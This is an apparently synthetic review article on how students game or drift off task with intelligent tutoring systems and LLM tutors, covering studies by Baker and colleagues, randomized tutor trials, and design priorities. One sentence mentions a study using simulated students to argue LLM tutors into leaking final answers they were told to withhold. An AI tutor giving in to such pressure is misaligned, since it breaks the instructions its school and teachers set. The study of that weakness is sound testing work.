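# How tutoring agents should respond when students go off task or game them

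## Tutoring programs, gaming and off-task behavior

A tutoring program is software that teaches one student at a time by setting work, responding to what the student does and giving help. Schools have used such programs for decades. Some students chat or surf the web when they should be working with the program, which researchers call off-task behavior. Others get correct answers from the software without learning the material, which researchers call gaming the system.

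Two kinds of tutoring program come up throughout the research. An intelligent tutoring system sets problems, checks each step, offers hints and keeps an estimate of what the student knows. An LLM tutor runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and talks freely with the student.

### One algebra problem in an intelligent tutoring system

The Cognitive Tutors, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, are among the most closely studied intelligent tutoring systems. *Cognitive Tutor Algebra I* (Corbett, 2002) reports that more than 125,000 American students used the algebra and geometry versions in the 2001–2002 school year. Koedinger's talk on the design, *Learning Science and Technology to Understand Your Domain and Improve Student Learning*, uses the equation 3(2x − 5) = 9 as an example.

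The program contains if-then rules that can solve the equation 3(2x − 5) = 9 in the ways students do. One rule multiplies out the parentheses and gives 6x − 15 = 9. Another divides both sides by 3 and gives 2x − 5 = 3. Both steps are correct, so the tutor accepts either one and bases its later hints on the path the student took. A further rule reproduces the common mistake of multiplying only the first term, which gives 6x − 5 = 9. If the student types that, the tutor shows a message explaining that the second term needs multiplying too. Mistakes that match no known misconception turn red.

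The student can also ask for help at any step and get a hint sequence, a set of increasingly detailed hints. Corbett describes three levels: a goal, general advice on reaching it, and concrete advice for the current step. For the equation above, the sequence might start with "remove the parentheses" and end with "write 6x − 15 = 9". Designers call a final hint that gives the answer a bottom-out hint. It ensures that no student stays stuck, and Koedinger and Aleven, in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*, a review written around 2021, treat it as turning the step into an example for the student to learn from. But it also lets students get the answer to any step by clicking through the hints.

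The tutor estimates the probability that the student has learned each rule. In Koedinger's example, the probability is 85% for one rule and 45% for another. After each response, the tutor uses Bayes' theorem to revise the probability based on whether the response was right, then adds the chance that the student learned the rule on that step.

Some invented round numbers show the arithmetic. Suppose the estimate stands at 0.45, a student who knows the rule slips one time in ten, a student who does not know it guesses right one time in five, and each step teaches the rule to one in ten of those who lack it. After a correct response, Bayes' rule gives

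0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.2) = 0.79

and the allowance for learning lifts that to 0.81. A second correct response brings the estimate to just over 0.95. Had the first response been wrong, the estimate would have fallen to 0.18.

The tutor uses these estimates for mastery learning, in which the student advances only after showing the required skills. It keeps choosing problems that exercise the weak rules until the estimate for each rule reaches a threshold, typically 0.95. In a small trial that Corbett reports, 12 students who worked to mastery averaged 85% on a later test, and 10 students who did a fixed set of problems averaged 68%. The mastery group spent 15% more time.

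A patient student can game a tutor that uses mastery learning and reach the next lesson without having learned the current one. Mastery learning ought to make gaming pointless, because the tutor credits a skill only when the student gets the step right on the first try, and gives more problems to anyone who clicks through the hints. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, a 2004 study of middle-school mathematics classes by Baker, Corbett and colleagues, explains why this fails in practice. The tutor eventually runs out of problems and reassigns old ones, and teachers move slow students on so that they keep up with the class.

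### What changes with an LLM tutor

An LLM tutor takes free text, so a student can type an equation, half a thought, a complaint or a question about football and get a reply. The tutor has no list of steps, fixed hints or threshold to pass unless a developer adds them.

A language-model tutor's behavior comes from the model's training and from the system prompt, the instructions that a school or developer gives the model before the student writes anything. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, studied a school tutor built in three layers. The bottom layer was a general model such as GPT-4o, the middle layer was a prompt from educational researchers that favored guidance over direct answers, and the top layer was the teacher's instructions for the lesson. One teacher instructed the model, in paraphrase, to act as a coach, withhold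 final answers and help the student think aloud.

Without instructions of that kind, students mostly get full help straight away. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) used a five-level scale to rate how directly 14,637 model replies helped 203 students in a university AI course. More than 95% of the replies fell under "Explaining" or "Solving". These students had little need to click through a hint sequence, because the first reply usually gave as much help as the last hint would have.

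Instructions to withhold answers are also weaker than a fixed hint sequence, since a student can argue with the tutor. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) tests this with simulated students, which are language models that try to talk the tutor into giving away a final answer it was instructed to withhold (answer leakage).

### Gaming the system

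The usual definition comes from Ryan Baker, who has led much of this research. To game a system is to try to succeed by exploiting its properties when one could be learning the material and using that knowledge to answer. Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008), in *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, list two forms in the mathematics tutors they studied:

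- rapid hint requests, in which the student asks for help again and again until the tutor gives the answer
- systematic guessing, in which the student enters 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, or clicks every checkbox, until the tutor accepts something

Rarer forms of gaming depend on the software. Students have picked material they had already memorized, or restarted problems in a program that saved progress only at the end of each problem.

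Gaming resembles cheating, but it uses a loophole rather than breaking a rule. The 2004 classroom study compares it to the SAT, the American college admission test, for which preparation companies openly teach students to exploit the structure of the questions to guess better. Most people accept that, but not copying from a neighbor. The hint button is there for students to press, so a student who presses it five times in ten seconds has broken no rule. A tutor that accused a student of dishonesty for gaming would therefore usually be wrong.

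Gaming does not always hurt the student. Harmful gaming occurs on steps the student does not know and is associated with poor learning. A student who already knows how to multiply out parentheses and clicks through the hints to save typing loses little. Some apparent gaming may even help, as when a student clicks quickly to the last hint and then studies it as a worked example. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* cites earlier research that found both harmless actions and good learning behavior among those flagged by detectors (models that infer gaming or off-task behavior from logs or messages). The clicks can look identical in all these cases, so speed alone is poor evidence of harm. The student's prior knowledge and results on a test taken without the tutor are better evidence.

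### Off-task behavior, and a title Baker regretted

A student is off task when they disengage from both the tutor and the learning task. In the 2007 paper *Modeling and Understanding Students' Off-Task Behavior in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Baker counts three forms: conversation about anything other than the subject; solitary activity, such as browsing the web or leafing through a magazine; and inactivity, when the student stares into space or rests their head on the desk for at least 20 seconds. Asking a neighbor about the mathematics and pausing briefly to think both count as on task.

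By this definition, gaming is not off-task behavior, because a student who enters 1, 2, 3, 4 is actively using the tutor. The 2004 study, *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom: When Students "Game The System"*, classed gaming as off-task because learning was not the student's main goal. Its results fit that grouping badly, since gaming was much more strongly associated with poor learning than chatting or idling was. *Gaming the System*, a later retrospective by Baker, expresses regret about the title. The group dropped the idea after that paper, but other researchers continued to cite it.

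The behavior is much older than the name. Tait, Hartley and Anderson reported it in 1973 among students who took computer lessons over a teletype, a typewriter connected to a distant computer. Around 2000, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger wrote about one form of it, which they called "hint abuse". A high-school student called the whole phenomenon "sleazing", and some researchers and teachers used the word, but it was too insulting for most publications. Baker held a contest to find a better term, and the computer scientist Desney Tan won with "gaming the system". The term first appeared in print in 2004, in the classroom study and in *Detecting Student Misuse of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* by Baker, Corbett and Koedinger. According to Baker, the general term helped researchers see the same behavior in other kinds of learning software.

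### The same behaviors in a conversation

An LLM tutor may have no hint button or checkboxes to click through, but a student can get much the same results by typing. The table pairs each classic behavior with its nearest counterpart in chat. The last column gives an innocent explanation, since most of these messages have one.

| With an intelligent tutoring system | With an LLM tutor | What else it could be |
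|---|---|---|
| Rapid hint requests | "I don't know", repeated until the tutor has done the step | The student is lost and cannot say where |
| Systematic guessing | A run of quick guesses, each meant to draw a correction | Honest attempts that the student wants checked |
| Going straight to the last hint without trying the step | Pasting in the problem and demanding the answer, or arguing for it | The student wants a worked example, or is checking finished work |
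| Off-task conversation with a classmate | Unrelated talk with the tutor itself | A greeting, a joke or a short break |
| Solitary off-task activity, such as surfing the web | Using the tutor for something unrelated, or leaving for another site | Looking up something the task needs |
| Inactivity | No reply, or a bare "ok" | Thinking, or working on paper |

Unrelated talk has changed the most. In older classrooms, students chatted outside the software, which registered only a pause. Now they can bring up unrelated topics in their conversation with the tutor, which has to reply.

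Guessing is the hardest to recognize. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), a study of cybersecurity students, 27.9% of the conversations in which the student sent a single query were requests to check and fix something, and 4.0% were requests for the solution. It is hard to tell from a log of such messages whether a student wants their reasoning checked or is just trying to get the correction.

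How common these behaviors appear to be in chat depends a good deal on what researchers count. In *What the submission does not show* (2026), requests such as "Solve this problem" appeared in 70% of students' mathematics chatlogs. In the same study, only five of 15 students kept the same main way of prompting across three tasks, so a demand for the answer may reflect the task as much as the student. *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) counts single messages in a university Python course, so its figures are much lower: 7.0% sought the answer directly and 13.4% probed what the system would do.

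The highest counts need some caution. In *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (2025), a study of an assistant for vocational students, 40.1% of user messages contained phrases such as "give me" or "answer", but a keyword count like this also includes messages from students asking whether an answer is right. In the same study, 81.9% of messages had no clear link to the students' enrolled modules, which suggests that students used a course tool as a general assistant. By contrast, Liu and colleagues studied 1,479 school conversations in which teachers had set a specific task, and rated 71% as fully on track and fewer than 1% as substantially off track.

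It is also unclear how much of the harm seen in older systems occurs in newer ones. In Lee and Park's data, knowing how directly the model helped students did little to improve predictions of their results on three later exams, once those predictions accounted for the students' earlier achievement and their behavior in the dialogue.

### Three aims that can conflict

A tutor's response has to serve its instructional goals, meaning what the student should be able to do afterwards without help. It should also respect learner autonomy, the student's real say over what to work on, how, and with how much help, and protect rapport, the ease and trust between student and tutor. A single reply can often do all three. For example, a good hint given when the student wants it teaches something, leaves the next move to the student and causes no friction.

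A tutor's aims can conflict when a student games it or goes off task. If a student demands an answer, refusing may protect learning, but it overrides the student's request and may sour the conversation. If the tutor gives in, the student may be content but still unable to do the step. Baker and colleagues set out several hypotheses in 2008 about why students game, including that they want to regain control in a program that leaves them few choices, and that they make less effort for a tutor they believe does not care whether they learn. If either is right, a stricter tutor could lead to more gaming. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) takes up a related idea, that gaming may be an extreme form of self-regulated learning, in which students plan and manage their own work.

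*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) offers some direct evidence of the conflict in chat. It compared two tutors in the same university biochemistry course. The flexible tutor asked guiding questions but gave the answer when pressed, while the strict one was meant to reply only with guiding questions until the student showed understanding. The researchers scored students' resistance to scaffolding, which is partial help that lets a student do a step they could not do alone. A demand for the direct answer counted as one point and ignoring the help as half a point, averaged over all the tutor's attempts to scaffold. Resistance was 0.156 with the flexible tutor and 0.326 with the strict one, although conversations with the strict tutor also ran longer, averaging 14.5 messages against 9.0. Strictness may not account for the whole difference,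 because students used the strict tutor later in the semester, when they were more tired and closer to their exams.

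## Deciding which behavior matters most for learning

Students resisted the stricter biochemistry tutor about twice as much as the flexible one, and any measure against gaming or off-task behavior risks similar resistance. Designers therefore need to know which behavior harms learning enough to justify that risk. Evidence from intelligent tutoring systems suggests, though not conclusively, that gaming does. With LLM tutors, the clearest harm comes from unrestricted access to answers, and a more common problem may be that students hardly use the tutor.

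### The classroom study that singled out gaming

For their 2004 study, Baker and colleagues watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 in five mathematics classes at two suburban American schools. The students spent two class periods on a Cognitive Tutor lesson about scatterplots. They took a pre-test after a narrated slide presentation and a post-test after the tutor lesson, so the change in scores reflects work with the tutor rather than the slides. The average score rose from 40% to 71%.

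Two observers watched the students in an order fixed before class, so that they wouldn't favor whoever was most entertaining. They looked at each student for 20 seconds, out of the corner of the eye, and recorded the first behavior they saw. This produced 563 observations, about eight per student. Students were on task in 82% of them.

| Behavior | Share of observations | Students seen doing it at least once | Correlation with post-test score |
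|---|---|---|---|
| Off-task conversation | 11% | 41% | −0.19 |
| Gaming the system | 3% | 24% | −0.38 |
| Inactivity | 3% | 21% | −0.08 |
| Solitary off-task activity | 1% | 9% | −0.08 |

A negative correlation means that students who did more of a behavior tended to score lower. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores associated with that behavior, which is about 14% for gaming and under 4% for off-task conversation. Gaming predicted post-test scores about as well as pre-test scores did (0.32). Of the four behaviors in the table, only gaming had a statistically significant correlation. When the researchers controlled for pre-test scores and general mathematics achievement, the correlation for gaming changed only slightly, to −0.34.

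The result was hard to reconcile with the time-on-task hypothesis, an older idea that students learn less simply because they spend less time on the material. Off-task conversation took up nearly four times as much class time as gaming, so if lost time were the only cause, conversation should have been the stronger predictor of lower learning.

The contrast in the table is less certain than it looks. With 70 students, the gap of 0.19 between the correlations for gaming and conversation has a standard error of roughly 0.15, so it could easily be chance. The result also depends on few observations of gaming. Only three percent of the 563 observations, or about 17, showed gaming, and they came from 17 different students, so most of those students must have been seen gaming only once. Having so few observations per student usually weakens a correlation, so the true link could be stronger than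 −0.38, but it also makes any label on an individual student unreliable.

The study was also a broad search. Baker has since said that a study designed to test just one hypothesis would not have included gaming. A finding from such a search needs to be confirmed with other students.

### Eight gamers and 24 similar students

Students who gamed also knew less to begin with, so gaming might be only a symptom of not knowing the material. To check this, Baker and colleagues split the 17 gamers at their median gaming frequency, 10% of observations. The eight frequent gamers averaged 8% on the pre-test, and none scored above 17%. The 53 students never seen gaming averaged 49%, too far ahead for a fair comparison, so the researchers picked out the 24 who had also scored 17% or less.

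| Group | Pre-test | Post-test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 frequent gamers | 8% | 44% | 36 points |
| 24 students never seen gaming, with similar pre-tests | 7% | 68% | 61 points |

The frequent gamers started at almost the same level but gained about three-fifths as much. If the two kinds of student really learned equally well, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in ten (p = 0.10). The study's test statistic implies a standard error of about 14 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5 points in the gamers' favor to 53 points against them. Data from eight students are too few to settle whether the two groups learned differently.

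A larger sample would have narrowed that interval but would not have shown that gaming caused the loss, because nobody assigned students to game. The frequent gamers may have cared more about finishing than about learning, or have given up on hard material, and either attitude could have lowered their scores even if the tutor had offered no hints to click through. Matching on the pre-test does not remove such differences, and scores of 7% and 8% are a weak measure of how far each student was from understanding. The researchers recognized that if gaming is only a symptom, a tutor that blocks it could reduce gaming without improving learning.

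Treating these correlations as causal would be misleading, as another result from the same classes shows. Students who talked more with the teacher or a classmate about the mathematics also did worse on the post-test (−0.24), even after the researchers controlled for earlier achievement. This doesn't justify stopping students from discussing mathematics. Frequent gamers talked more about the mathematics, and they may have been getting answers from people as well as from the software, or the teacher may have gone over to students who were visibly gaming.

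So the comparison makes it less likely that poor starting knowledge explains the whole gap. Arguing that gaming itself harms learning requires a plausible mechanism and, preferably, an experiment.

### Harm at the step and lost practice

Cocea, Hershkovitz and Baker (2009), in *The impact of off-task and gaming behaviors on learning*, examined how these behaviors harm learning. They distinguished immediate harm, in which a student learns less from the step where the behavior occurs, from aggregate harm, in which the student gets through less practice. Gaming tended to do immediate harm, while off-task behavior fitted the aggregate pattern.

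When solving 3(2x − 5) = 9, a student who clicks to the last hint and types 6x − 15 = 9 completes the step without multiplying anything out. A student who chats for five minutes still has to expand the parentheses afterward. This suggests that the student who chatted can make up the lost practice later, but the one who gamed the step needs another problem that uses the same skill.

Off-task behavior hurts learning, even though the 2004 study found no significant link for any single form of it. With 70 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.235 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of the size it saw for conversation. Baker's *Modeling and Understanding Students' Off-Task Behavior* reports a later meta-analysis by the same group, which found that students who were off task more learned less.

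A recent trial allows a rough estimate of how much the lost practice affects scores. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) estimated that each hour of practice on Khan Academy, a free mathematics site, raised middle-school scores by about 0.0072 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average, and a gain of 0.1 standard deviations lifts a student from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile.

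A student who has 45 minutes of practice a week and spends 11% of it chatting, as in the 2004 classes, loses about five minutes a week, or three hours over a 36-week school year. That would reduce learning by about 0.02 standard deviations. A student who is off task half the time would lose more than 13 hours, reducing learning by about 0.1 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise and reflects the effect of the practice program as a whole, but it suggests that ordinary chatting has very little effect on learning, while habitually not working has a larger one.

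### What gaming predicts years later

Gaming in school also predicts results beyond the lesson. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, a study of ways to reduce gaming, cites Pardos and colleagues (2014), who linked gaming to lower state test scores, and Adjei and colleagues (2021), who linked it to lower college enrollment.

*Effect of Gamification on Gamers* suggests that gaming may reflect a student's broader educational struggles. The long-term findings fit that explanation at least as well as they fit the idea that clicking through hints at 13 keeps a student out of college. The findings give designers a reason to treat persistent gaming as a warning that a teacher should see, but they do not measure how much a student would gain if the tutor made gaming impossible.

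### A randomized trial of two GPT-4 tutors

Few studies of AI in schools can separate cause from correlation. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes a review in which Stanford researchers found strong causal evidence in 20 of more than 800 papers.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the trial most directly relevant to answer-seeking. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practiced mathematics with different kinds of help. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same GPT-4 model but drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of direct answers. A control group had no AI and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, relied on traditional resources.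 The sessions covered about 15% of the year's curriculum.

During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than in the control group and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On a later exam without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, which would turn an average of 60 out of 100 into about 50. The restrictions in GPT Tutor removed most of this loss but did not clearly raise exam scores above the control group's.

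The difference between the two tutors showed only on the unassisted exam, and both looked successful during the practice sessions.

Random assignment shows that access to GPT Base caused the lower exam scores, but not that asking for answers was the reason, because the researchers did not control how students used the tutor. The evidence for that link comes from the chat logs. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that most GPT Base users simply asked for the answer, while GPT Tutor users asked for help and tried the problems themselves. Asking for the answer is close to gaming, and it probably led to the lower scores.

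According to PsyPost, GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so some students may have done badly because they had studied wrong solutions. Current models make far fewer mistakes in high-school mathematics, so students are less likely to study wrong solutions, but they also have less reason to check an answer before copying it.

Lee and Park, by contrast, found little link between direct help and later exam results. But their students chose how to use the model, so those who got more direct help may have differed from the others in ways that hid an effect. The randomized trial is better evidence on whether unrestricted answers can harm learning. How often they do so with other students and newer models is still unknown.

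### When the tutor refuses and students stop asking

It is also unclear why GPT Tutor produced no gain. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that students may have lost interest once they realized the tutor would not give them the answers. Their coauthor Alp Sungu also worked on the Turkish trial.

The Khan Academy trial gives this suggestion some support. Oreopoulos and Low followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two grades to use Khan Academy in daily remedial sessions. Those grades also used Khanmigo, Khan Academy's LLM tutor, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial work, often with other practice software.

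In the second year, 96% of the students whose records the researchers could match tried Khanmigo at least once, but few kept using it. A typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, which is when a tutor ought to be useful. The program raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI.

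The researchers also sorted the messages that students did send during exercises:

- 39.4% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, such as a number with no explanation
- 24.2% were clicks on suggested prompts
- 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning
- 12.6% took little effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer
- 9.3% were off task, including requests for jokes, raps and essays

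Oreopoulos and Low directly counted messages that resembled gaming and off-task talk within the conversation, which most trials do not do. Together, these made up about a fifth of the messages. But they did not measure how much students learned after each kind, so the count cannot be used to rank them by harm. Even the largest group is ambiguous, because a bare "48" may reflect minimal effort or be exactly the reply that the tutor's question called for.

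Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that many students tried to get the answer from the tutor and largely stopped using it when it refused. That account is plausible, but no group in the trial used a version of Khanmigo that gave answers, so nobody can tell how much of the drop in use the refusals caused. Students may equally have found typing a nuisance or not known what to ask.

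A tutor can prevent a student from copying answers and still fail to teach if the student leaves. Leaving is also harder to notice in a log than gaming because it produces no messages.

### The Maryland trial and the Goblins study

Two studies from fall 2026 seem to disagree about whether an AI tutor helps. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland worked on both, and neither measured gaming.

The first is a randomized trial, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, which covered 2,379 Maryland undergraduates and their 30 instructors in fall 2025. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned half of the instructors to add a GPT-4o assistant that drew on course materials. Where they could compare sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant, enough to move a median student down to about the 36th percentile.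 Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the evidence was weaker. Participation on the course website, such as discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

Of the requests students made to the assistant, 73.8% sought information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% sought feedback on the student's own work. The first category combines requests to explain a concept with requests to do the homework, and Liu, Sweet and colleagues acknowledge that it is not direct evidence that students were offloading their work.

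A bigger difficulty is that few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those did so for a single session. If these users accounted for the whole fall in grades, their grades would have had to drop by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15). A few sessions with a chatbot could not plausibly cause a drop that large, which would put an average student in the bottom 1% of the class.

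Something else must account for most of the result. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few hard graders could shift a group's average. Having an official assistant could also conceivably have made students more willing to use other chatbots, which they could access anyway. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, the university's provost told Palmer (2026) that the study had produced no clear findings, and the university has held back the wider launch.

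The study also did not test a tutor that withholds answers. Instructors could switch the assistant into a mode that guided students toward an answer, but Bartanen notes that only two instructors had that mode on at the end of the term. In the default mode, the assistant gave answers directly, so students had no need to ask repeatedly to get them.

The second study, which Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results*, looks more encouraging. It examined Goblins, a mathematics practice site whose AI tutor helps through text, speech and a virtual whiteboard. In Arizona, 6,000 middle-school students had access to it, and teachers chose the problems. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all.

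The researchers compared students who used the site a lot with students who did not, and students who do more mathematics practice may well be the ones who would have scored higher anyway. The number of problems solved is also a poor measure of how students solved them, since a student who worked through two problems a week counts the same as one who got most of each solution from the tutor. The participation figures are more useful to a designer. Half of the students reached two problems a week, whereas by a common rule of thumb only about 5% of students use educational software as its makers intend. However, only 6% of the students spent half an hour a week on the site.

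*Making AI Tutoring Productive* offers a stronger comparison. Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to use the same practice software with or without an AI tutor, which avoided giving direct answers. Students with the tutor attempted fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right.

On a test a week later, the tutor's benefit was clearest among students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher than those without it on the first kind of exercise they had practiced, but the difference was only marginally significant. The AI tutor would have looked like a failure if judged by the number of problems completed, just as GPT Base had looked like a success.

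### An order of priority

For a designer with limited time, this evidence supports the following order.

1. Deal first with students who obtain answers to steps they cannot yet do. In older systems this behavior has the strongest link with poor learning and a plausible way of causing it, and the Turkish trial shows that a chatbot which hands out answers can lower unassisted scores. The response should be narrow. In the 2004 classes there were three non-gamers with very low pre-tests for every frequent gamer, so a restriction on all weak students would mostly hit the wrong ones.
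2. Next come long or repeated absences from the work, whether the student is talking, browsing or doing nothing. An hour of practice has a measurable value, and a student who misses many of them falls behind.
3. Then look for students who keep making mistakes and never ask for help. The Tennessee results suggest that this is very common with a tutor that withholds answers. It ranks below lost practice because researchers have not yet shown that more conversation with such a tutor would raise scores.
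4. Leave brief chatter, and gaming on steps the student already knows, for last. Both cost so little learning that a tutor can often ignore them.

The case for ranking gaming first is stronger for students who do not know the material than for students in general. A tutor that cannot tell whether a student who games knows the material should be slow to restrict anyone. It can start with changes that make gaming less attractive without accusing any particular student.

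## Why students game, and designing help that is harder to misuse

Designers can make gaming less attractive by removing students' reasons for it or by putting obstacles in the way. The best-supported reasons are frustration with hard problems and dislike of the subject. Unclear lessons may also contribute, but the evidence for this is only correlational. Obstacles such as delays can reduce gaming, but students get around some of them, and the obstacles also slow down students who use help well.

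### What teachers expected and what students reported

In their 2008 article, Baker and colleagues tested 13 possible reasons for gaming. They first asked 18 teachers to each pick the three most likely reasons. The teachers' classes used ASSISTments, a mathematics practice system that offers hints and breaks a problem into steps when a student gets it wrong. Twelve teachers picked frustration, 11 picked a lack of drive to do schoolwork, and nine picked performance goals, which here means caring more about finishing the problems than about learning from them.

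The researchers then gave questionnaires to 102 and 108 students in two studies of Cognitive Tutors, and to 323 students in a study of ASSISTments. They correlated the answers with how often a detector flagged each student as gaming.

The teachers were right about frustration. Students gamed more if they agreed that many problems were frustrating because they were too hard (a correlation of 0.23). When asked what they disliked about ASSISTments, nearly everyone in the top quarter for gaming described some frustration, such as hard problems, poor wording or too much to read. Other students mentioned frustrations much less often.

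There was almost no evidence that performance goals lead students to game, although researchers and teachers had expected them to matter. Students answered a question about what kind of problems they would like best, with options ranging from easy problems they would do well on to problems that would teach them a lot even if they looked less smart. Their answers had practically no correlation with gaming (−0.03). Urging students who game to value learning over finishing may therefore not address the cause.

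Dislike of mathematics was more closely linked to gaming than the teachers expected, since only four of them had picked it as a reason. ASSISTments students who liked math class gamed less (−0.21), as did those who considered themselves good at math (−0.26). The evidence on drive was mixed. Cognitive Tutor students who said they try to finish whatever they start gamed less (−0.26), but only two of eight related questions in the ASSISTments study gave any support, which would happen by chance about one time in four.

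Some students may game because of learned helplessness, the belief after repeated failure that effort makes no difference, though the support for this is weak. The question closest to this idea was whether students believed they could do well at math by working hard. Students who believed this gamed slightly less (−0.12), but those who thought some people are "just good at math" did not game significantly more.

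Low knowledge is a better explanation for when students game than for which students do. Students tend to game on steps they find hard, but observers in the 2004 classes never saw most of the weakest students game.

Boredom is harder to judge from a questionnaire than by observing students as they work, because a student can find mathematics dull in general without being bored at the moment of gaming. *Exploring the relationships between design, students' affective states, and disengaged behaviors* (Doddannara, Gowda and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research on an intelligent tutoring system and a puzzle game in which boredom came before gaming and occurred alongside it.

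The questionnaires did not support the ideas that students game to regain control or because they think the tutor does not care about them. But the first idea was poorly tested, because the two questions were about whether students felt in control when they used a computer or the tutor, not whether they wanted more control than they had. The result is no reason to stop offering choices, but designers cannot yet count on choices to reduce gaming.

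All these correlations are small. The largest, 0.26, accounts for about 7% of the variation in gaming. The researchers tested some 40 questions, so they could expect about two to reach significance by chance. The results for frustration and for liking math class are strong enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the result for believing in effort is not. The ASSISTments survey came at the end of the school year, so a year of gaming and learning little could have left students frustrated and disliking math.

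### Gaming and off-task behavior have similar motives

A student who dislikes mathematics can also avoid it by chatting. In his 2007 paper, Baker compared the motives for off-task behavior with those for harmful gaming, using two questionnaires given to Cognitive Tutor students. The table shows how strongly each attitude correlated with the two behaviors.

| Attitude or tendency | Off-task behavior | Harmful gaming |
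|---|---|---|
| Dislikes mathematics | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Lacks drive to study | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Dislikes computers | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Dislikes the tutor | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Passive-aggressive (for example, works slowly on unwanted tasks) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Has performance goals | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Is anxious about using the tutor | 0.04 | −0.04 |

The first three attitudes go with both behaviors to a similar degree, yet the two behaviors had a slightly negative correlation (−0.14) across 429 students. Baker suggests that a student who finds the lesson hard may game, while one who could do the work but doesn't want to may chat. Baker also suggests that students who want the teacher's approval may prefer gaming because it is less noticeable, and that sociable students may prefer talking to a neighbor.

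If going off task and gaming the tutor are different ways to avoid the same work, stopping one could increase the other. Baker gives the example of a tutor that makes a loud noise whenever a student seems to be off task. The student might learn to type any answer every 20 seconds to keep it quiet. That would replace off-task behavior with gaming, which probably does more harm to learning.

The correlation is poor evidence that this switching happens, though. It compares different students rather than tracking what students do after they are stopped from chatting. A student who is chatting cannot click through hints at the same time, which would produce some negative correlation even if no one switched. The detector may strengthen the correlation, because it lowers its estimate of off-task behavior when a student asks for a lot of help. Switching is still a plausible risk, so anyone who tries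 to reduce one behavior should measure both.

### Lessons that students game more

Software designers can change lessons more easily than students' attitudes. Baker, Corbett and colleagues, in *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces*, compared how well the lesson and the student predicted gaming. In a middle-school tutor, the lesson accounted for 55% of the variation in gaming and the student for 16%. In an algebra tutor, each accounted for 18%, but it took 58 students to match the predictive power of 21 lessons.

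To find out what made the lessons different, the team listed 79 features, from the reading level of the hints to clutter on the screen, and recorded them for the algebra lessons. They then used a statistical method to sort the features into six groups that tended to occur together. One group accounted for 29% of the variation in gaming. Lessons with more gaming tended to have these features:

- the same number stood for two different things in a problem
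- hints referred to abstract principles
- reading the hints did not help students on later steps
- hints did not give a direction, such as "try a larger number"
- the meaning of the toolbar icons was not obvious
- the problems had little text beyond the mathematics itself

Most of these could leave a student confused. In a problem about 5 boxes of 5 pens, for example, the hint "multiply by 5" could refer to either 5. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* suggests, plausibly, that students become confused and frustrated, then start to game because the program's features do not meet their needs.

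The model accounted for about 55% of the variation after the team added two more features: whether students could easily see where to start, and whether the lesson consisted of solving equations. In equation-solving lessons, students gamed less and were off task for only 4.4% of their time, compared with 14.1% in other lessons.

The 55% figure probably overstates what a designer could achieve. With 79 features and only 21 lessons, some features will fit the data by chance. Even if none of the 79 were linked to gaming, we would expect about four to reach statistical significance, and only three did individually. The result for the whole group is somewhat stronger because the team tested only six groups. The method still identifies good candidates for an experiment, but it doesn't prove that they cause gaming. Later papers, including *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, have cited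 the findings as evidence that a system's design matters for gaming.

The published paper reported that students gamed more in lessons without any story or scenario, but Baker, de Carvalho and colleagues, in *Erratum*, later traced this to an error in their analysis. Among lessons with some text, those with less text had more gaming. Lessons with no text had less gaming than that pattern would predict. So it would be a mistake to add a story to every problem that is only an equation.

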